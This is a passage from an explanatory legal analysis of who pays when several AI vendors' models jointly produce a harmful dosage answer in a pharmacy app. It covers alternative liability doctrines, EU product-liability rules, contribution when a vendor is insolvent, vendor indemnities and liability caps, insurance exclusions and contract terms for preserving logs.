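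The rule would fit the earlier example in which X's and W's models both write "eight" and the app shows whichever answer arrives first, if the company didn't record which one the patient saw. If both vendors were negligent, each would have to prove that the patient saw the other's text to avoid liability. The rule wouldn't fit an app that had called only one of the two models, because the other vendor's model would have written nothing for the patient. The rule also normally requires the patient to sue everyone who might have caused the injury.

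*Ybarra v. Spangard*, a California case from 1944, may be more helpful when the evidence is inside the defendants' organisations. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't know who in the hospital had caused it. The court allowed an inference of negligence against all the doctors and nurses responsible for the patient, and expected them to explain what had happened. An injured app user is in a similar position, but X, Y and Z might reply that they are independent suppliers and never had the user in their care.

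Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models that people misuse or that carry out cyberattacks. A patient who asks an innocent question about a painkiller presents a different problem. According to Axios, the main federal law specifically on AI so far is the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. For now, the patient has to rely mainly on state law.

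### Srinivasan's objection: one system, one chain of command

In June 2026, Anita Srinivasan argued on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that these rules assume a single AI system. Under that assumption, a person authorises a particular system to act, and an injured person can find out who developed it. Both conditions may fail when one agent chooses others from different companies while it works, because no person selected that combination and the deployer may not know which agents took part.

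Srinivasan identifies three resulting problems. The component parts doctrine assumes that a manufacturer chose the components in advance. Respondeat superior, the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' acts at work, requires someone who authorised the action. And a court can't divide fault among joint wrongdoers without a record of what the agents sent each other.

The objection is weak in the case of the pharmacy app, because people at the company chose all three vendors and the order in which their models would run. It is more serious for an agent that can hire any other agent it finds online.

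Under the EU directive, a manufacturer keeps control of a component if it authorises or consents to the component's integration, so a company that lets its agent choose from an approved list should remain liable for the choice. But under Recital 18, merely making a connection technically possible doesn't count as consent, so a company whose agent picked an unknown partner might deny responsibility. The patient's best reply would be that designing an agent to rely on unknown partners for medical questions was itself a defect.

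The problem with respondeat superior seems smaller, because a company can be negligent in how it sets up a system even if nobody authorised a particular answer. The Hamm court held the clinic responsible without requiring a human decision behind each reply. Schneier would go further and have the law treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. AB 316's wording denies the defence of AI autonomy to every company that developed, modified or used the AI in question, although Srinivasan also objects that it doesn't specify which of several companies loses the defence. Srinivasan is right that the law doesn't determine how to divide liability among them.

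The third problem is the hardest to solve. Presumptions and alternative liability help a patient who knows the possible defendants but can't prove which one caused the harm, as in *Summers*, where both hunters were known. If an orchestrator called an agent and kept no record of it, none of these rules helps the patient identify whom to sue. Srinivasan's proposals to require a record of each handover and verifiable identities for agents would address this gap.

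Srinivasan also wants legislators to choose a rule for dividing liability, and one option is to presume that the orchestrating agent's developer is primarily responsible. This would work well for the pharmacy app, where the company wrote its own orchestrator. But in Perplexity's Computer, the orchestrator was Anthropic's Claude. Read literally, the presumption could make Anthropic primarily responsible for a product that Perplexity designed and sold. A presumption against the company that offers the finished system would avoid this and be closer to the EU's rule for manufacturers.

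## Dividing the cost between the companies

The patient will probably sue the pharmacy company, because its name is on the app. If the company pays for the whole injury, it can bring a contribution claim to recover part of the money from others who share the liability. It normally has to prove that the others were liable too, and a court or arbitrator then sets each company's share. Unlike the patient, the pharmacy company can't recover much from X without proving that X's model wrote "eight", so the logs and replays matter most at this stage.

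The EU's Product Liability Directive largely leaves contribution to national law, with an exception for small software companies. The pharmacy company can't recover anything from Y under the directive if Y is a small enterprise and their contract waives the pharmacy company's right of recourse. The patient can still sue Y directly.

### When one company can't pay

Suppose the loss is €900,000, and a court sets the shares at 50% for X, 30% for the pharmacy company and 20% for Y. Z has no share because it sold only a filter for abusive content. X is insolvent and pays nothing. The table assumes that the patient sues the pharmacy company first wherever the law allows a claim for the full amount.

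| Rule | Patient receives | Pharmacy company bears | Y bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company owes only its own share | €450,000 | €270,000 | €180,000 |
| Joint and several liability, and whoever paid bears X's share | €900,000 | €720,000 | €180,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with X's share spread in proportion | €900,000 | €540,000 | €360,000 |

Under the first rule, the patient loses €450,000 because X is insolvent. Under the second, the pharmacy company pays €900,000 and recovers €180,000 from Y. If the patient had sued Y instead, Y would have recovered €270,000 from the pharmacy company and borne the other €630,000. Under the second rule, therefore, whichever company the patient sues bears X's €450,000 share.

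Under the third rule, the remaining shares of 30% and 20% become 60% and 40% of the whole loss, whichever company the patient sues. Section 426 of Germany's Civil Code follows this rule by making the remaining debtors cover what one of them can't pay. Somebody has to bear X's half, and the patient is the only person in the case who had no part in building or selling the app. Y may still find it unfair to pay twice its share.

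Insolvency is a real risk for AI companies. Character.AI, the chatbot company in the *Garcia* case, was once worth more than $1 billion. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* reports that the company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In early December, the company announced a bid of just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. A company with a contribution claim against an insolvent vendor usually has to share what is left with other unsecured creditors. If X's estate paid 10 cents on the euro, the pharmacy company would recover €45,000 of X's €450,000 share.

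Bankruptcy can also put evidence at risk. Character.AI has said that user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. Anyone who needs a failed vendor's records should ask the bankruptcy court to preserve them before a sale.

### What the vendors' contracts cover

The vendors' standard indemnities would not give the pharmacy company an alternative to a contribution claim for the overdose. An indemnity is a promise to cover a customer's losses when an outsider sues, but the standard ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cover only claims about intellectual property, such as copyright.

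The table combines OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), from November, with the May 2025 version of its services agreement. OpenAI replaced that agreement in January 2026, but ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, indicates that the liability cap is the same. The other columns use Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the 2025 text of Google Cloud's terms for specific services. Google's cap comes from SaaSGuard (2026), an automated review of Google's general terms.

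| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Output that is modified or combined with other companies' products | Excluded | Excluded to the extent that the claim arises from this | Only unmodified output from Google's own models is covered |
| Responsibility for output | Customer must check accuracy and suitability | Customer must check suitability and warn users that facts may be wrong | Customer is responsible for its choice of safety filters and for its AI agents' actions |
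| General cap on liability | Payments in the previous 12 months | Fees in the previous 12 months | Fees in the previous 12 months |
| Medical use | Not intended for diagnosis or treatment | Customer decides whether a human should review output | No clinical use, and no use in place of professional medical advice |

Microsoft offers one indemnity for its services and another for its models' output, according to State of AI, an anonymous comparison of vendors. The output indemnity, called the Customer Copyright Commitment, also concerns intellectual property. Microsoft's standard customer agreement has long capped liability for subscriptions at 12 months' payments and excluded claims based on combining its products with those of other companies.

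A cap can matter more than the shares a court sets. Suppose the pharmacy company paid Y €20,000 in the year before the overdose. If a 12-month cap applies to its contribution claim, it recovers €20,000 instead of €180,000 or €360,000 and bears €880,000 of the loss. Whether a cap limits a claim based on statute rather than contract depends on the cap's wording and on national law. Anthropic's broad cap applies to any damages "arising out of or related to" its terms, including claims for negligence and strict product liability. The same clause excludes indirect losses, so a vendor could argue that it owes its customer nothing for money paid to a patient.

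None of this binds the patient, but a vendor that has to pay the patient may be able to recover the money from its customer. Under the May 2025 agreement, customers had to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the applications they built, and the cap did not apply to indemnities. If a solvent X had the same terms, it could ask the pharmacy company to reimburse the whole €900,000, even though X's share is half. A court might refuse to enforce the indemnity for harm that X's model caused, but a small company can't rely on that.

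Google's terms could lead to a similar result in a different way. Google classes its ban on clinical use as a use restriction. Carahsoft publishes a version of Google's general terms for American public bodies, which requires customers to cover claims arising from breaches of use restrictions, as far as the law allows. If a private pharmacy's contract contains the same clause, using Gemini to advise patients on doses may break the contract and require the pharmacy to indemnify Google. ConductAtlas reports that Google extended its restrictions, including its ban on "high-risk activities", to AI agents in October 2026.

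Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to the data they provide or to prohibited uses, but not every claim about their applications.

### Why combination exclusions matter

The exclusions for modified and combined output matter only for claims that the indemnities cover, so they make no difference to the overdose, which is an injury and isn't covered. Suppose instead that the app writes a leaflet that includes a long passage from a copyrighted medical guide. The passage was in X's draft, and Y's model copied it while rewriting everything around it.

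If X has OpenAI's terms, the indemnity doesn't apply where the output "was modified, transformed, or used in combination with" other companies' products. Read literally, this exclusion removes the indemnity for the whole leaflet because Y rewrote other parts of it, even though Y left the passage alone. Anthropic's exclusion applies only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the modification or combination. Under Anthropic's terms, the pharmacy company could use its edit log to show that the passage came from X unchanged, and ask X to pay.

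If Y uses Anthropic's terms, it has a separate defence, because those terms exclude claims arising from the customer's inputs and the passage reached Y's model as input from the pharmacy company. If X uses OpenAI's terms and Y uses Anthropic's, the pharmacy company may therefore have two copyright indemnities, neither of which covers the passage.

Google's wording is even narrower. The English version in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* covers "unmodified Generated Output" from a service "using only" Google's models, or versions of them adapted for the customer. Buying every model through Google wouldn't solve the problem, because Google Cloud also sells Anthropic's Claude. Its list of indemnified models includes Gemini but not Claude, and its terms exclude claims that arise from third-party models.

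Vendors have a reasonable argument for these exclusions. X can test its own model but not every rewriting model that a customer might add later, and an unlimited promise would make X pay for harm caused by products it has never seen. But when several models write a text together, combining X's model with others is the normal way to use it. If the pharmacy company persuades X to add an indemnity for injuries, the company should make sure that X's usual exclusion doesn't cancel the indemnity. A fairer clause would exclude harm only to the extent that another company's component caused it.

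Disputes about shares may also end up in separate proceedings. OpenAI and Anthropic both require arbitration, and a European customer's case against Anthropic goes to a single arbitrator in Dublin. One arbitrator might hear X blame Y and assign X 30% of the loss, while another hears Y blame X and assigns Y 10%. The pharmacy company would then recover 40% of its loss, even if a court that heard all three companies together would have assigned 70% to the two vendors. The companies could prevent this by all signing an agreement to settle such disputes in one proceeding.

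### Proposed rules for sharing the cost

Lawmakers could replace these contracts with a fixed rule for dividing the cost. The simplest rule would give primary responsibility to the company that operates the orchestrator. The pharmacy company chose the models, wrote the instruction to use one sentence and could have compared the dose with the label. Patients would also know whom to sue. But the company can't repair X's model, and a loss of €900,000 could bankrupt a small firm and leave the patient unpaid. An operator would have a strong reason to log every call if it could recover money from its vendors, but otherwise its logs would mainly be evidence of its own mistakes.

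Dividing the cost by causal contribution would charge vendors more when their models do more harm, so they would save money by making their models safer. A small supplier whose component made little difference would pay little. However, Shapley values and similar measures depend on the choice of reference and can require thousands of runs on old model versions. A small pharmacy company that can't afford its own experts and replays may have to accept a large vendor's figures. A company that caused much of the harm would also benefit if a log were missing. A court could counter this by charging any untraceable share to the company that should have kept the log.

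Another approach is to divide the cost according to each company's ability to prevent the harm. This follows a long-standing idea in the economics of law, associated with Guido Calabresi, that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. Suppose a label check costs the pharmacy company €5,000 and retraining X's model costs €2 million. The label check is cheaper for one app, but if X has 1,000 customers with the same problem, retraining costs only €2,000 per customer. The cheapest way to prevent the harm therefore depends on whether the court looks at one app or at all of X's customers.

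This rule favors small firms with little control, but it can penalize a company for gaining more control. If Z starts to offer dosage checks, it takes on liability that it could have avoided by selling only an abuse filter. Keeping logs can also increase a company's liability, because a record of earlier warnings shows that it could have acted. Judging companies by what they should have been able to do would reduce both problems, but courts would have to define that standard for each kind of component.

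Strict liability with compulsory insurance helps the patient most. In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed making operators of high-risk AI systems liable without proof of fault, but the proposal never became law. It also assumed that vendors would have to hold insurance, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Operators could not have avoided liability by showing that they had taken care or that the AI had acted autonomously. The Parliament also wanted to ban contract clauses that exclude liability, even between businesses, which could have stopped large vendors from passing the cost to small customers through their standard terms.

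An insurer would pay the patient even if X were insolvent, and it could require good logs as a condition of cover. But a premium that a large vendor can easily afford could keep a small company out of the market. If insurers charge careful and careless companies the same, companies also have less reason to be careful. The insurers would still have to settle the dispute about shares between themselves.

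For an app like the pharmacy company's, it is probably best to make the operator pay first, with insurance and a guaranteed right to recover money from the vendors. The patient would then have one company to pursue, and that company would need the log to get its money back. This would work badly without limits on how far vendors can cap their liability, because a contract could reduce the operator's right to recover €180,000 to €20,000.

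### What insurers cover

Compulsory insurance also requires insurers willing to sell it, and some have been moving to exclude AI from their policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms. One version excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as harms such as defamation. Another excludes only harms such as defamation, so it would remove cover for the doctor falsely accused of fraud but keep it for the overdose. The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" AI exclusion for some policies that cover directors and professional mistakes.

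These exclusions are optional, so the pharmacy company needs to check its own policy. If the policy contains the broader exclusion, the company may have no cover for the overdose even though it wrote none of the text, because that exclusion depends on whether generative AI was used, not on who supplied the model. The company should also ask its vendors about their policies, because a vendor without cover has to pay its share from its own funds and is more likely to become insolvent.

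Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re insures the performance of AI models, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI errors. The policy pays if a model performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. This suits a single model better than a chain, because X's model could perform as well as before while Y's deletions make the app more dangerous. The pharmacy company would therefore want a policy based on the whole app's performance, and would need to keep the app's original test results to prove any decline.

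### Contract terms that preserve the evidence

The pharmacy company can't do much about the insurance market, but it can try to secure the evidence it needs for a contribution claim. The AI providers' standard terms help very little. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement promised notice only of updates that materially reduced what the service could do. An update that kept every feature but made the model less accurate about doses might not have required notice. Anthropic's commercial terms have no clause on notice of model changes or on keeping logs. Google keeps prompts only as long as it reasonably needs them to generate the answer, unless the customer allows it to keep them longer. The company's own log may therefore be the only record.

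Some terms restrict even that log. Under Google's 2025 terms, customers who connect Gemini to Google Search may store the answers only for 90 days to improve how the app displays them, or for six months in a user's chat history. They also may not modify the answers without Google's permission, so having Y rewrite them could break the contract. Google has since revised its rules on this feature, so the company should check the current version.

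A contract that supports later attribution would include these terms:

| Subject | What the vendor should agree to |
|---|---|
| Log retention | Keep inputs, outputs and version records for at least six months, and for as long as a dispute lasts once the customer reports an incident |
| Model changes | Give 30 days' notice of planned changes to the model, its servers or its filters, and same-day notice of urgent repairs |
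| Old versions | Keep every version the customer used for at least three years, and rerun it on request with an independent expert present |
| Cooperation | Answer questions within five working days, and let the customer share the answers in confidence with the other vendors and investigators |
| Missing records | Accept that an arbitrator may presume that a record the vendor failed to keep would have counted against it |

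Three years matches the EU directive's basic time limit for the patient's claim. Vendors will probably resist this term most, since old models take up storage and computing power. An investigation needs only a stored copy, which costs much less than keeping the model in service for customers.

The cooperation term has to mention the other vendors because ordinary confidentiality clauses can stop them from comparing evidence. Under Anthropic's terms, for example, a customer may share Anthropic's confidential information only with its own staff, agents and advisers unless the law or a court requires more. Standard duties to cooperate are also narrow because they apply only to indemnity claims. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which it has since replaced, required anyone seeking an indemnity to preserve and share the relevant inputs and outputs. The May 2025 agreement required only "reasonable cooperation".

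A small pharmacy company may not be able to negotiate any of this. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, discussing research by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, describes large providers that offer take-it-or-leave-it standard contracts and disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services. The firm adds that negotiating separately with every supplier is hard when the supply chain keeps changing.

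Even so, the company can save a dated copy of each vendor's terms, since they change often. Google Cloud's log lists 11 dates between January and July 2026 on which it revised its terms for specific services. Before cancelling a contract after an incident, the pharmacy company should also get the vendor's written agreement to keep its content. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI would delete a customer's content within 30 days of termination unless the law required it to keep the content or the two had agreed otherwise in writing.
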